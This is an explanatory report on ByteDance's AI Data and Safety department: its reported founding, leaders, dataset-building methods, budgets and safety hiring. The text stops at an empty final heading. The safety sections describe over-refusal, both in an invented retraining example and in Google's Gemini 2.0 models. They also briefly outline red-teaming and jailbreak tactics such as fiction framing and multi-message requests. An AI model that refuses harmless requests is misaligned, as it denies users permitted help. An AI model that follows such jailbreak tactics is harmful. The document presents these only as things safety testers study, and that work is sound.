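# ByteDance's AI Data and Safety department

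## What was reported and how ByteDance's AI work is organised

AI Data and Safety (Chinese: AI数据与安全) is a department of ByteDance, the Chinese technology company behind TikTok. It supplies data for training ByteDance's AI models and, according to some of the company's job advertisements, also tests whether those models are safe. The department came to public notice on 11 August 2026, when the Chinese business-news outlet 36Kr (36氪) reported that ByteDance had merged several data teams into a new top-level department. The article was titled *继Seed、Flow后，字节又成立一个AI一级部门，直指「数据」* (roughly, "After Seed and Flow, ByteDance sets up another top-level AI department, aimed squarely at data"). ByteDance did not answer 36Kr's request for comment. Much of what outsiders know about the department therefore comes from unnamed sources.

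### ByteDance and its top-level departments

ByteDance's best-known products are TikTok and Douyin, its short-video app in mainland China. The business unit around that app is also called Douyin. Kelly Zhang led that unit and ByteDance's wider China business before turning to the company's video-editing apps in 2024, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly puts CapCut and Dreamina under TikTok executive Zhi Ying* (2026).

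Two younger departments do most of the AI work. Seed is the research organisation that builds ByteDance's foundation models, the large general models on which the company builds many products. Flow makes the products, chiefly the chatbot Doubao and its overseas version, Dola. On 30 July, before the August report, ByteDance merged the product team of Feishu, its workplace software, with Doubao's, as TechNode reported in *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026).

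Accounts differ on when Seed was created. The South China Morning Post, in *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, dates the department to early 2023, after ChatGPT's release. 36Kr says ByteDance created both Seed and Flow as top-level departments at the end of that year. Both could be right if a team used the name Seed for some months before ByteDance made it a top-level department, though this is a guess. The same question comes up with AI Data and Safety.

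Wu Yonghui leads Seed. ByteDance hired Wu in early 2025 from Google, where Wu had spent 17 years and held the senior title of Google Fellow. The South China Morning Post reported that Wu would report directly to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, rather than to Zhu Wenjia, then the head of Seed. Several team leaders who had reported to Zhu began reporting to Wu at the same time. According to *字节Seed大重组*, an October 2026 overview of Seed by TMTPost (钛媒体), Zhu stayed on to run the applied side and also reported to Wu from October 2025.

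No outlet has published a list of the powers that come with top-level rank (一级部门, literally "first-level department"), so reporting lines are the best clue. The head of Seed reports directly to the chief executive, Liang Rubo. In *字节组织架构新调整*, from November 2026, DoNews described a new "second-level department" inside Seed, which builds the infrastructure for selling access to models. Its head, Wu Di, reports to Xiang Liang, who was among the team leaders who moved under Wu Yonghui in 2025. If Xiang still reports to Wu Yonghui, there are two managers between Wu Di and Liang Rubo.

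No outlet has said that the head of AI Data and Safety also reports directly to Liang. Nor has any published a budget for the department. The sums in 36Kr's report are for particular kinds of training data. The department has its own staff, since ByteDance formed it by moving whole teams, but how freely it can hire is unknown.

"First-level department" can also refer to the top level within Seed. TMTPost uses the term this way for five units, including the safety and alignment unit that Seed created in October 2026. Those units are at least one level below the company's own first-level departments. 36Kr's wording is less ambiguous because it places AI Data and Safety in parallel with Seed, Flow and Douyin.

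### What 36Kr reported

The story appeared in Intelligent Emergence (智能涌现), which 36Kr owns. 36Kr's sister site KrASIA then published an English version by Cheng, *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*. The English version uses "AI data and security" because the Chinese word 安全 covers both safety and security. ByteDance uses "AI Data and Safety" in its English job advertisements.

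36Kr cites multiple independent sources for the department's existence, rank and leader. It attributes the start date to several people familiar with the matter, and the description of the department's work to several people close to it. For the list of merged teams, it cites no source and says only that it "has learned" this. All the sources are anonymous, and 36Kr does not say whether any of them worked in the department or had seen an internal announcement.

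The department's main job is reportedly to provide data for all of ByteDance's foundation models, across all media, from setting standards to checking quality. ByteDance formed the department from several teams, and 36Kr names three of them.

The first is Global Data, which Fu Yue set up in 2023. 36Kr counts Fu among TikTok's founding team. Global Data began with about 100 people and served overseas businesses such as Dola and TikTok. Later it took over buying data for Seed's model training and controlling its quality. Its staff included product managers, data engineers, procurement specialists, quality inspectors, and people working on security and compliance, so at least one of the predecessors had some safety function before the merger.

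The second team, DMC, is the group's "data middle platform" (数据中台). In Chinese technology companies, a middle platform is a service that many business lines share so that each doesn't have to build its own. The third, AIDP, was the AI data platform under Flow. The Chinese text presents the three as examples, so ByteDance may have moved other teams too.

36Kr does not list any team from Seed, which strengthened its own data work that same summer. On 20 August, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) covered a restructuring of the foundation-model team. TMTPost later reported that the restructuring created a unit called Pretrain Data under Li Chenggang, bringing together people who had prepared text, code, images and speech for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model. After August, ByteDance therefore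 had two units supplying data to its foundation models, one inside Seed and one alongside it. It is unclear how the two divide the work, but the existence of Pretrain Data suggests that the merger did not bring all of ByteDance's AI data work into one place.

According to 36Kr's sources, ByteDance began integrating and formally establishing the department in early June 2026 and had not finished by August. The teams did overlapping work, and ByteDance was still sorting out the structure. In the Chinese text, the company was also "优化人员", literally "optimising personnel", which in Chinese corporate speech often means cutting staff. Cheng's English version uses the milder phrase "clarifying the organizational structure and staffing". It is unclear from the original whether anyone lost a job.

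### How much the other stories add

The news spread across the Chinese technology press within hours, but most of the coverage repeated one report rather than confirming it independently. Phoenix's (凤凰网) *字节跳动成立AI数据与安全一级部门，王赢磊任负责人* (2026) summarised Intelligent Emergence's report and credited it. TechNode's English brief cites IT Home, a Chinese technology site, and adds nothing to 36Kr's account. Wei's (魏) *字节成立AI数据与安全部门* (2026), in Beijing Business Today, repeated the main points and added that ByteDance had not responded by that paper's deadline either.

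A second set of reports does seem to have a separate origin. At 15:18 on 11 August, Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *曝字节AI数据安全负责人傅越将离职* (2026) that Fu Yue, "head of AI Data and Safety" at ByteDance, would soon leave and that Adam Wang would take over. Phoenix credited an account called Shen Xiaofei (申小飞), which cited insiders. Later that afternoon, Yang (杨) reported the same news on DoNews in *消息称字节AI数据与安全负责人傅越将离职* (2026), but credited a different account, Dachang Ribao (大厂日爆). The two versions share whole sentences, so they probably come from one text and should count as one source.

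This strand supports 36Kr on two points, the department's name and Wang's arrival. Neither version mentions a merger of data teams. Phoenix's version doesn't mention top-level rank either, and Yang takes that point from Intelligent Emergence. 36Kr is therefore the only source for the rank, the list of teams and the June date. Its story is detailed and cites several people, and nobody has contradicted it, but the other outlets that report the department's rank all rely on it.

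### Fu Yue and Wang Yinglei

Yang gives the fullest account of both careers. Fu Yue earned an undergraduate degree from Peking University, worked as a strategy consultant at Boston Consulting Group, and then earned an MBA from MIT's Sloan School and a master's in public administration from Harvard's Kennedy School. In 2017 Fu joined Tencent, one of ByteDance's main rivals, as a deputy director of strategy research. Fu moved to ByteDance in 2018, working first in TikTok's trust and safety department, which deals with harmful content and abuse on the platform, and then in operations for TikTok's shopping business.

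Fu left in May 2022 to found a start-up with colleagues. Phoenix identifies it as Hawa, or Bridgy (好话), a platform for connecting flexible workers, and Fu as its chief executive. Fu returned to ByteDance in October 2023 to take charge of training data, and built Global Data, according to *字节AI数据部门“升咖”，但还是没有交给科学家* (2026), by the Chinese business-commentary outlet Zimubang (字母榜). Citing other media, Zimubang wrote on 13 August that Fu had already announced this latest departure inside the company. Fu's plans were still open at that point, and another start-up was possible.

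The successor, Wang Yinglei, also known as Adam Wang, comes from TikTok too. Wang ran its live-streaming business, which a person close to ByteDance told 36Kr had once been among TikTok's largest sources of revenue. In August 2025 TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told all staff by email that the core product team would merge with the trust and safety product team. Wang headed the merged team, called "platform responsibility". Yang reports that Wang answered to Zhi Ying, who ran TikTok's product and operations, and that Wang kept the post through another reorganisation that October.

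Both leaders had dealt with content safety at TikTok before they took charge of AI data. Neither came from model research, and Zimubang questioned that choice within two days of the news. Wang's experience of merging a product team with a safety team is relevant to the new job, but no source reports that ByteDance chose Wang because of it.

### How new the department is

ByteDance was already hiring for a team called AI Data and Safety in early May 2026, although nearly every headline called the department new. That was about a month before the integration began, by 36Kr's dating, and three months before the story. On 7 May, the job site Foundit showed a ByteDance advertisement from Singapore for a *Data Operations Analyst (AI Data & Safety)*, marked "Posted 20 hours ago". The advertisement describes "the AI Data and Safety team" as helping to improve Seed's models and the products built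 on them. The job is in a subdivision called "Data Annotation and Evaluation Operations", whose staff organise the people who label examples and grade model answers.

The reports of Fu's departure also suggest that the department existed before Wang led it, since they treat Fu as the head of AI Data and Safety and Wang as the replacement. They are weaker evidence than the advertisement, which comes from ByteDance itself and predates all the press coverage. The reporters were writing in August and may have applied the department's current name to Fu's older job as head of training data.

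The advertisement doesn't make the unit's rank clear, because ByteDance calls it a "team", which can mean almost anything in job advertisements. The evidence best fits a sequence in which Fu's organisation took the name AI Data and Safety by early May at the latest, ByteDance began to fold DMC, AIDP and other teams into it in June and gave the enlarged unit top-level rank around then, and Wang followed as head. ByteDance may instead have decided on the top-level department in the spring and hired under its name before moving the teams. Either way, the department was founded before 11 August, when the public learned of it.

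### How large it is

Reported staff numbers are approximate and incomplete. Global Data started with about 100 people in 2023 and grew with Seed's needs, but no outlet gives its size just before the merger, and there are no figures for DMC or AIDP. 36Kr describes the merged department as "a data organisation on the scale of a thousand people" (一个千人规模的数据组织) in a passage about how hard it will be to keep such an organisation agile, but gives no source for the figure.

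The figure of about a thousand staff for the department is also hard to reconcile with another in the same story. 36Kr writes that more than a thousand people evaluated data just for Seedance, ByteDance's video-generation model. If all of them belonged to the new department, hardly anyone would be left to work on language, code or speech. Many of the Seedance evaluators may work elsewhere in the company or for contractors, or "on the scale of a thousand" may only mean a four-digit number. 36Kr does not reconcile the two figures. Around a thousand is a fair order of magnitude for the department, but it is too imprecise for calculating something like a ratio of data staff to researchers.

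### Since August

ByteDance does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied the department's new rank between August and early December 2026. It does deny some stories about its staff. In September, TechNode's *Doubao says reports of mass layoffs in its general-session team are inaccurate* (2026) covered a denial that Doubao had laid people off and cut half of one team, with a statement from the company's head of public relations, Liu Xing. The lack of a similar denial here is only weak evidence for 36Kr's report, because a false rumour of layoffs hurts a company in a way that a story about promoting its data teams does not.

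ByteDance has kept reorganising the units around the department. In October Seed set up its own Alignment & Preparedness team and began a worldwide search for ten researchers, AsiaOne reported in *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). In November Seed absorbed the engineers behind ByteDance's service for selling access to models. On 3 December TechNode, citing 36Kr, reported that Zhi Ying, Wang's former boss at TikTok, was taking over ByteDance's video and image creation apps, and that the team building models for one of them would report to the head of Seedance. Neither the November nor the December report mentions AI Data and Safety. No outlet has reported whether ByteDance has finished the sorting-out that 36Kr described in August, or on what terms the department now works with Seed.

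## The case that the department exists to supply training data

36Kr's sources describe AI Data and Safety as a supplier to both model teams and product teams. Zimubang compared it to a manufacturer's supply chain. Algorithm engineers state what they need, and data staff then find raw material, organise production, check the output and send what passes inspection to be used in training.

ByteDance's recruitment text fits this account. Its careers site describes a team that works "across the data lifecycle", whose tasks include "translating user feedback and benchmark outcomes into data requests". (Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks.) Analysts run projects for language, vision, speech and video models. They bring in outside vendors and experts, write guidelines for the people who label examples, and check the resulting data. The advertisement also lists "user growth" among the duties,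 so the job went slightly beyond supplying data.

The best argument for a shared supplier is that models with different needs draw on the same resources. A team training a video generator and a team training a world model (a system that simulates physical or digital environments) may well want the same footage. If each team buys it separately, ByteDance can pay twice, and its buyers can bid against each other.

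A shared department can also carry information from products back to models. In *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026*, Cheng cites a source who blamed the slow progress of ByteDance's coding models on a lack of feedback from real use. Product teams had been reluctant to use the company's own coding model because of its limitations. Even Trae, ByteDance's coding tool, initially connected to DeepSeek and Claude Code as well. In 2026 ByteDance began requiring several application departments to use Seed's models. A data department with staff from both Flow and the wider group is well placed to turn those departments' complaints into training examples.

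### From a model's failures to a tested dataset

ByteDance has not published an account of how the department makes a dataset, but Seed has described its own methods in detail. *Seed-Coder* (2025), a Seed paper on a family of open coding models, describes the process from collecting code to training on it. Papers on ByteDance's video models cover steps that mattered less for code, such as buying material and having people label it. All these papers came out before the merger, so they show how ByteDance made datasets then, but not which team does each step now.

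Work begins with finding out what a model lacks. Suppose a coding model repairs 70 of 100 faulty programs in Python but only 40 of 100 in Rust. Staff would sort the 60 Rust failures by cause. If most involved faults spread across several files, more short Rust programs would help little, and the team should ask for whole projects instead. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), a paper on a small model from outside ByteDance, describes how developers ran the model on a small set of coding tasks, grouped the failures, and used the gaps to choose which software projects to turn into new training tasks. Seed's coding researchers wanted general programming skill, so they started from a very large and varied collection of code.

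A data team next needs a definition of good data that other people can apply. Seed's researchers settled on four qualities for a file of code: readability, modularity (whether each part has a separate and sensible job), clarity and reusability. They chose not to turn these into fixed rules. The earlier OpenCoder project had used more than 130 hand-written rules, and experts disagree about what such rules should reward. Extensive comments, for example, might help a model learn what the code means, or they might only dilute the code with prose. Appearances can also mislead a human reviewer. The paper reproduces a tidy, well-explained Python script that should print "Freezing" in cold weather but never can, because it requires the temperature to be below 0 and above 1 at once.

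Seed's coding researchers could rely on public material. They took code from GitHub, where programmers share projects, and from web archives. They also gathered 74 million commits (saved changes, each with an explanatory note) from 140,000 projects that each had at least 100 stars from users, 10 forks (copies made by other developers), 100 commits and 100 days of upkeep. The model had to use the note and the surrounding files to predict which files the programmer had changed and how.

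Good video is harder to get. For *Goku* (2025), a video model from ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, researchers combined 11 million public clips with 25 million in-house ones, and some of their raw material came from partner organisations. The Seedance team bought large amounts of film and television and used almost nothing from Douyin, according to Cheng in *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Language models broke the footage down into scripts and storyboards. To improve movement, the team sought out films with plenty of running and jumping, and it also recorded video games. ByteDance bought films even though it owns a vast store of short video, which is a good argument for having a procurement team.

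The next step is annotation, and Seed had a model do much of it for code. The researchers drew 222,066 files at random and had DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a rival company's model, score each from 0 to 10 on the four qualities. They then trained a much smaller model to predict the scores, which made it practical to grade the whole collection. Seed's video researchers used the same method with human labels. For *Seedance 1.0* (2025), annotators described the actions, camera movements, appearance and style in a set of clips, and the researchers trained a model on those descriptions to caption the rest. In post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's skills and behaviour, annotators also picked the best and worst videos on a single quality, provided that the best was no worse than the worst in other respects.

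Models can write training examples where suitable ones do not exist. Seed's coding researchers gave language models real code snippets, programmers' notebooks and forum discussions, and asked them to produce questions and answers. Questions written by models tend to be too neat, so the researchers collected styles from public examples, blended pairs of them into new ones, and reworded the questions to match. Models also got hard problems wrong more often, so a filter for correct answers removed many of the most useful examples. To save them, the researchers had the model write tests alongside each solution, run both in an isolated sandbox, and revise its failures until the tests passed or it ran out of attempts. The finished set held about 3 million question-and-answer pairs.

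Cleaning removes far more data than any other step. Programmers copy code constantly, so the researchers used digital fingerprints to find identical files and approximate matching to find near-copies. They also discarded files with syntax errors. In *Seed-Coder*, this cleaning came before any grading and cut the raw data by about 98%. For example, 1,000 gigabytes of raw code would shrink to about 20. The quality filter then dropped roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of files, which would leave about 18. The actual collection came to about 1 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, in 89 programming languages.

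Video needs its own kind of cleaning. The Seedance 1.0 researchers cut long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds and cropped out logos and subtitles. They grouped clips that looked alike or showed the same thing, and kept only the best of each set of near-duplicates. They then counted the remaining clips, trimmed categories that had too many, and acquired more for categories that had too few, so cleaning can lead to new requests for the data buyers.

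Quality checks have to cover the graders as well as the data. When Seed's coding researchers scored web pages for quality, neat layouts earned shopping sites and documentation high scores, while forums scored low despite containing useful material. The researchers therefore set different thresholds for different kinds of site. They also removed any training text that shared ten consecutive words with the main coding benchmarks, because a model that has already seen a test can score well without having improved.

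Finally, someone has to check whether the data improved the model. The cleanest method is to train two versions of a model that differ only in their data. Seed's coding researchers did this kind of test during pretraining. They compared a model trained on data from their filter with one trained on data cleaned by minimal rules alone, and presented the benchmark scores as evidence that the filter worked. Each test requires an extra training run, so no company can afford one for every data purchase.

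Comparing one finished product with the next is easier, but a data team learns less from it. For *Seedance 2.0* (2026), ByteDance's researchers rated videos from 1 to 5 and counted 3 or above as usable. When the models worked from text, the usable share for motion rose from 47% with Seedance 1.5 to 98% with 2.0, and the share for following instructions rose from 54% to 85%. The share for aesthetics barely changed, from about 97% to 96%. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 also led both video leaderboards on Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous outputs.

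Several practitioners called Seedance 2.0 "a victory for data", but ByteDance changed more than the data. Zeng Yan, who leads the Seedance model, had argued for at least 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while some colleagues preferred about 100 billion. A person familiar with the matter told 36Kr that the model succeeded because Zeng insisted on both a large enough model and rich enough data. The results show that ByteDance's data was good enough for a leading model, but not how much of the improvement came from the data.

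### Staff and budgets

Seedance has more than 1,000 evaluators, according to 36Kr, while many leading video start-ups would consider a few dozen a large team. Cheng's June article on ByteDance's priorities, also based on 36Kr's reporting, gives a review team of more than 2,000. The figures could both be right, since 2,000 is also "more than 1,000", and they may come from different dates or count different groups.

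36Kr adds that each Seedance algorithm engineer often has more than ten data staff in support, which is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Cheng's Seedance feature describes a lean team with about a dozen core algorithm engineers, and a dozen data staff for each would total about 150 people. Either the ratio leaves out most of the evaluators or it covers many more engineers than the core group. By any of these counts, data staff far outnumber the people designing the model.

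These staff have to deliver data quickly enough for the engineers' experiments, and they collect feedback from users. One person inside the algorithm team works with them full time, in a role that people close to Seed compared to a product manager for data. This person knows what training requires and can explain it clearly to the data team. The engineers still build some data and do some of the finer cleaning themselves.

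The reported budgets are smaller than one might expect from the staff numbers. At the beginning of 2026, ByteDance had set aside more than $10 million for data to train world models and coding models, and could add more at any time. In June, Cheng reported that the 2026 budget for world-model data alone had reached eight figures in yuan (between about $1.5 million and just under $15 million at the June exchange rate), the largest data budget for any of ByteDance's model types. The coding budget had to be smaller, so the two together probably came to between $10 million and $30 million. The reports don't say whether the sums include wages, and they leave out Seedance's film footage.

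One data supplier said that ByteDance spends three to four times as much on world-model data as other companies do. According to one Seed employee, internal tests in early 2026 put ByteDance's world models about 10% behind the best available. Wu Yonghui wants the team to release at least one world model by the end of the year and compare it with Google's Genie 3. Spending heavily on data in an area where its models are weak is what one would expect if ByteDance uses data to fix particular shortcomings.

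ByteDance's data teams also compete with one another. 36Kr calls this 赛马 ("horse racing"), meaning that a company gives several teams the same problem and compares their results. The teams divide by field, such as world models, code and difficult academic subjects, and they have to calculate the return on investment of every data project. That calculation must be difficult, given how much a clean test costs. 36Kr also warns that the scarcest data today may be worth little in six months, so even a cheap dataset could be a poor investment if it arrives late.

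### A market for expert work

Developers had less data to buy when they could take most of what they needed from the public internet. The internet has plenty of finished reports but few records of how people produced them, including how they interpreted a vague request, looked for context, and made and corrected mistakes. 36Kr calls such records "process data" (过程数据). They are usually in companies' private code and in the traces of employees' daily work. Developers want them most for fields such as medicine, law and scientific research, where general models still struggle.

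Companies that can supply this kind of expertise have grown very quickly. Mercor began as a platform that used AI to hire engineers. Its annualised revenue rose from $500 million in 2025 to more than $2 billion by June 2026, and 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models. In 2025 Handshake, originally a recruitment site for students, started organising lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs to produce training data. Zimubang writes that the annualised revenue of that business grew from between $5 million and $10 million to nearly $1 billion within about a year.

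Developers have also begun to buy reinforcement-learning environments, which imitate workplace tools such as spreadsheets and web browsers. An AI agent attempts a task in the environment and learns from whether it completed it. Zimubang cites a Business Insider report that Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with Mechanize, a start-up that builds these environments. At Scale AI, a company that began with data labelling, almost half of new projects involve them. Meta has started recording its employees' keyboard and mouse activity as training data.

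36Kr reports that American laboratories spend billions of dollars a year on data (数十亿美元). At least one English version mistranslates this as "tens of billions", while Cheng's correctly has "billions". Mercor's figures make that amount plausible. If Mercor earns $2 billion a year and 91% comes from model companies, it alone would receive about $1.8 billion from them, although the $2 billion is annualised, which means it projects revenue from a short period over a whole year. 36Kr also reports, without giving a source, that Anthropic set aside more than $1 billion for reinforcement-learning data in 2025. If that is right, Anthropic's budget for one type of data was more than thirty times ByteDance's reported budget for world models and coding together. 36Kr says American companies overall spend only several times as much as Chinese ones, so ByteDance's published figures probably cover a small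 part of what it spends on data.

Companies in China compete for people as well as datasets. Tencent has spent months recruiting from ByteDance's data teams, offering up to three times candidates' existing pay. Tencent and Alibaba have both raised their budgets for buying data. A person in the data industry told 36Kr that large companies negotiate periods of exclusive access to a dataset, or pay to reserve a supplier's key staff for a time. A central department can strike bigger deals in this market than several small teams could, and can keep track of which datasets ByteDance has exclusive access to and for how long.

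### Duplicated work

ByteDance may have merged the teams simply to remove overlapping work and perhaps jobs. Data teams in different parts of the company could each have had their own buyers, vendors and software, and a company that requires a calculated return for every data project has an obvious reason to combine them. The department's high rank may have been a side effect of the merger. DMC served the whole group and AIDP belonged to Flow, so ByteDance may have wanted to put both where no single product or model department controlled them.

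However, saving money and supplying data are compatible aims. A merged team with fewer buyers still buys data, and lower costs are one of the main benefits of a shared supplier. It is less clear whether ByteDance wanted more and better data or just the same data for less. Its willingness to raise budgets during the year suggests it wanted more and better data, as does the horse racing, which means deliberately paying for some duplicated work. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the budget reports describe the period before the merger. Staff numbers and spending from before and after June would be much better evidence, but nobody has published them.

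The claim that the department supplies data for all of ByteDance's models also needs some qualification. ByteDance Seed's Pretrain Data unit combines data work for Omni, a new multimedia model, with data work for pretraining a very large model, according to a machine-translated report on the trading platform Webull. Seed's research page lists large-scale synthetic data and ways for AI to improve its own data among its pretraining topics.

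AI Data and Safety may handle the work that depends on suppliers, experts and large numbers of annotators, while Seed's researchers keep the processing closest to pretraining. Their work probably overlaps, though, because ByteDance has advertised for AI Data and Safety analysts to explore automated data scraping and ways of generating data with code and AI agents, which Seed's researchers also work on.

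## The case that the department also does safety work

The department's name suggests that it does more than supply data, but the other work could be safety or security, because the Chinese word in the name, 安全, can mean either. AI safety mostly means preventing a model from doing things that harm people, such as helping someone commit fraud, while security mostly means protecting systems and information from break-ins and leaks.

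Cheng translates 安全 as "security", while TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) uses "safety". The Chinese grammar helps a little in deciding what the word covers. 数据安全 is the usual term for data security, and Phoenix used it in a headline about Fu Yue's departure. But the department's full name puts 与 ("and") between 数据 ("data") and 安全, which makes them separate subjects, so the name probably means more than guarding the training data.

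ByteDance chose the English word "Safety", which is better evidence because the safety jobs on its pages concern how models behave. The department may also do security work, since Global Data employed people for that before the merger.

### What the job advertisements assign to the department

The fullest description comes from ByteDance's *Model Safety Analyst*, an undated advertisement for a job in Singapore that was online by September 2026. It opens with the same paragraph about the data lifecycle as the department's other advertisements. ByteDance then writes that the team's job is to find, monitor and reduce the risks of Seed's models through safety evaluation, safety training and policy research. This work covers language, vision-language (which take in images as well as text), audio and multimodal models.

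ByteDance also refers to "the Seed and AI Data & Safety departments". This is the closest the company has come to supporting 36Kr's claim that the two are at the same level, though departments within a company can differ in rank.

Safety evaluation starts with a set of requests and a rubric, a written guide to which answers are acceptable. People or another model grade the answers, and the share that break the rules is a score the team can compare across models and versions. ByteDance's *Model Safety Project Intern (Seed-Global Data)*, an advertisement for 2026 interns, includes scoring, sorting and comparing different models' responses in this way among the duties. A good test also contains harmless requests that look suspicious, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

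In red teaming, testers try to make the model fail by any means they can think of, such as disguising a request as fiction or spreading it over several messages. They can find faults that nobody thought to put in the test set, but their results don't show how often ordinary users would run into those faults, because the testers went looking for them. A team can turn a successful attack into a permanent test question.

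Safety training changes the model itself. In an early advertisement for a safety job in Global Data, ByteDance asked for applicants who either understood two common training methods or had worked in moderation or annotation. In the first method, supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In the second, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. Both methods depend on examples or judgements that people must produce, so a data department has a natural part in safety training.

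Policy research supplies the rules that testers and annotators apply. Staff keep up with academic work, other developers' practices and the law, then decide what a model should do when, for example, a user asks about medication doses. ByteDance wants this policy to meet "global and regional standards". Chinese rules require some testing of generative AI, so part of the work may be legally required.

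In the advertisement, ByteDance prefers applicants with degrees in subjects such as AI policy, law, political science and philosophy, and treats coding as useful but optional. It also warns them that they may have to look at hate speech, self-harm, violence and material concerning child safety. This resembles trust and safety work at a social-media company more than technical research into how models form goals. However, the warning covers only what staff might see, so it doesn't rule out tests for other dangers, such as help with hacking.

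### From a failed test to new training data

ByteDance advertised a job for Global Data, *Model Safety Data Synthesis Analyst*, that connects testing with data supply. The analyst looks through evaluation results for types of failure and for situations that the training data covers poorly, then plans synthetic examples to fill the gaps. ByteDance wanted synthetic datasets for text, images, audio and other media.

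ByteDance has not published an example, so this one is invented. Suppose testers give a model 200 requests for fake messages from a bank. When they type the requests, the model complies with 4 of them, or 2%. When they write the same requests on paper and upload photographs, it complies with 60, or 30%. The model has evidently learned to refuse these requests but often fails to do so when the words are in a picture. Training it on more typed examples would probably help little.

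Policy staff now have to describe the right answer. They might decide that the model should decline to write the message and offer to explain how banks contact their customers. They also need to say what remains allowed, such as helping a person who photographs a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine.

The data team then generates several thousand new pictures, with different banks, languages and handwriting, and makes half of them harmless. A model drafts the answers, and annotators check and correct them. As with coding data, the team removes anything that closely resembles one of the 200 test requests. The remaining examples go to the engineers who run the training.

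When the testers run the test again, the model complies with 10 of the 200 photographed requests, down from 60 before the training. But it also refuses 30 of 200 harmless photographs, up from 4. The training has made it too likely to refuse pictures of bank messages in general. The team adds more harmless examples and repeats the training and the test.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in Google's models. The 2.0 models were substantially safer than the 1.5 models but refused many harmless requests. Google trained the 2.5 models to refuse less, which can lower automated safety scores. Its staff read the flagged answers and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious. A safety team therefore needs people to check the answers that software flags, and ByteDance already has many people who grade model outputs for quality.

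### Safety work before the merger

Global Data was hiring for safety work before anyone reported a new department. The earliest advertisement found, also undated, was online by November 2024, about 18 months before the name AI Data and Safety appeared on a job site. ByteDance wanted someone to lead projects that looked for biases and weaknesses in its language models' safety systems. The person hired would also help write guidelines for annotators and work with trust and safety, legal, government-relations and public-relations staff. They would develop alignment methods (ways to make a model act as people intend) and put new training methods into practice.

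ByteDance's *Seed LLM Global Data* (2025), listed on a job site on 17 June 2025, advertised for a red-teaming analyst to organise attacks on multimodal systems with academic researchers and outside testers. The analyst would also make sure the findings reached the people responsible for training data, safety evaluations and deployment. ByteDance's *Senior Model Safety Analyst* advertised for someone to lead the evaluation work, ideally with at least five years' experience in safety or risk and some experience of managing a team. Global Data also sought safety interns, including through ByteDance's *Model Safety Policy Project Intern (Seed-Global Data)*. Together, these posts suggest a small working group with several levels of seniority, though ByteDance may not have filled them all.

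The clearest link between the old team, Global Data, and the new one, AI Data and Safety, is a job that ByteDance advertised for both, *Model Safety Analyst*. All five duties in the Global Data listing reappear in the AI Data and Safety listing in nearly the same words. The later listing adds a sixth, designing automated workflows for tasks such as generating safety data. It also mentions synthetic training data, which ByteDance had earlier given to a separate analyst, and drops computer science and engineering from the preferred degrees.

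The older advertisements end with a description of Seed, while the newer ones describe ByteDance as a whole. This fits the reported change from a team that worked under Seed's name to a department alongside it. Global Data already did some safety work and brought it into the department, so ByteDance probably didn't set up the department to begin that work.

### How much the advertisements can prove

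36Kr's sources described a department devoted to data. Cheng's English version does not list testing models for harmful behaviour among the department's responsibilities, and it mentions security and compliance only when describing Global Data's staff. The people quoted were close to the department, so their silence on safety is some evidence against it doing safety work. They may have left safety out because few employees work on it, or because they thought a business reporter would care more about the data.

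ByteDance's other advertisements also suggest that safety is a specialism within the department. The advertisement for analysts in Data Annotation and Evaluation Operations has the shared opening paragraph but none of the sentences on safety. Those analysts also evaluate models, but to measure their performance.

A job advertisement also shows only what an employer wanted someone to do. It doesn't show whether anyone took the job, how many colleagues that person has or whether the engineers act on the person's findings. Counting advertisements wouldn't help much either, because job sites copy them and ByteDance advertised at least one post under two names.

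All the safety job advertisements that list a workplace list Singapore, and in the one for synthetic safety data, ByteDance described Global Data as a producer of "international data". There is therefore better evidence of safety work on models and products outside China than on the Chinese version of Doubao, which other staff may test.

The analysts' authority seems modest. ByteDance advertises their job as turning results into "actionable insights to inform model iteration and product design improvements". The listed duties don't include the power to delay a release or require another round of training. The department's head may have that power, but no source reports it.

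Still, 36Kr's account and the advertisements are fairly consistent. A safety dataset goes through the same stages as a coding dataset, from defining what counts as good to checking the finished examples, so a broad description of the department could be accurate without mentioning safety. Most likely, the department does real safety work, but this work consists mostly of making tests and training examples and is a small part of an organisation whose main business is data.

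### Other teams that test ByteDance's models

ByteDance's AI Content Red Team is easy to confuse with the department's own red teaming, but it belongs to the company's trust and safety organisation, in a group for generative AI and emerging products. Wang Yinglei once led a TikTok team that included trust and safety product staff, but no source puts the AI Content Red Team under Wang.

The two groups do overlap. ByteDance wants the AI Content Red Team to test models as well as products and to investigate jailbreaks, which are disguised or reworded requests that get past a model's safeguards. But the team's testers follow a user's whole path through a product, and they work both before and after launch. They record each problem, its severity and the steps to reproduce it, then work with product and policy staff to check that the fix worked.

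A chatbot might give a safe answer in an ordinary conversation but a harmful one when it reads a web page for the user. The AI Content Red Team might find this fault while testing the finished product, and the product team could fix it by filtering web pages. AI Data and Safety would be more likely to treat it as a gap in the model's training and produce new training examples. ByteDance hasn't explained how the two groups share their findings or who decides which kind of fix to use.

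ByteDance Seed has its own Responsible AI team, one of the eight teams listed on its website. In October 2026, Seed decided to add the alignment department, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*. Any of these groups could have contributed to the safety of a particular Seed model.

### Published test results

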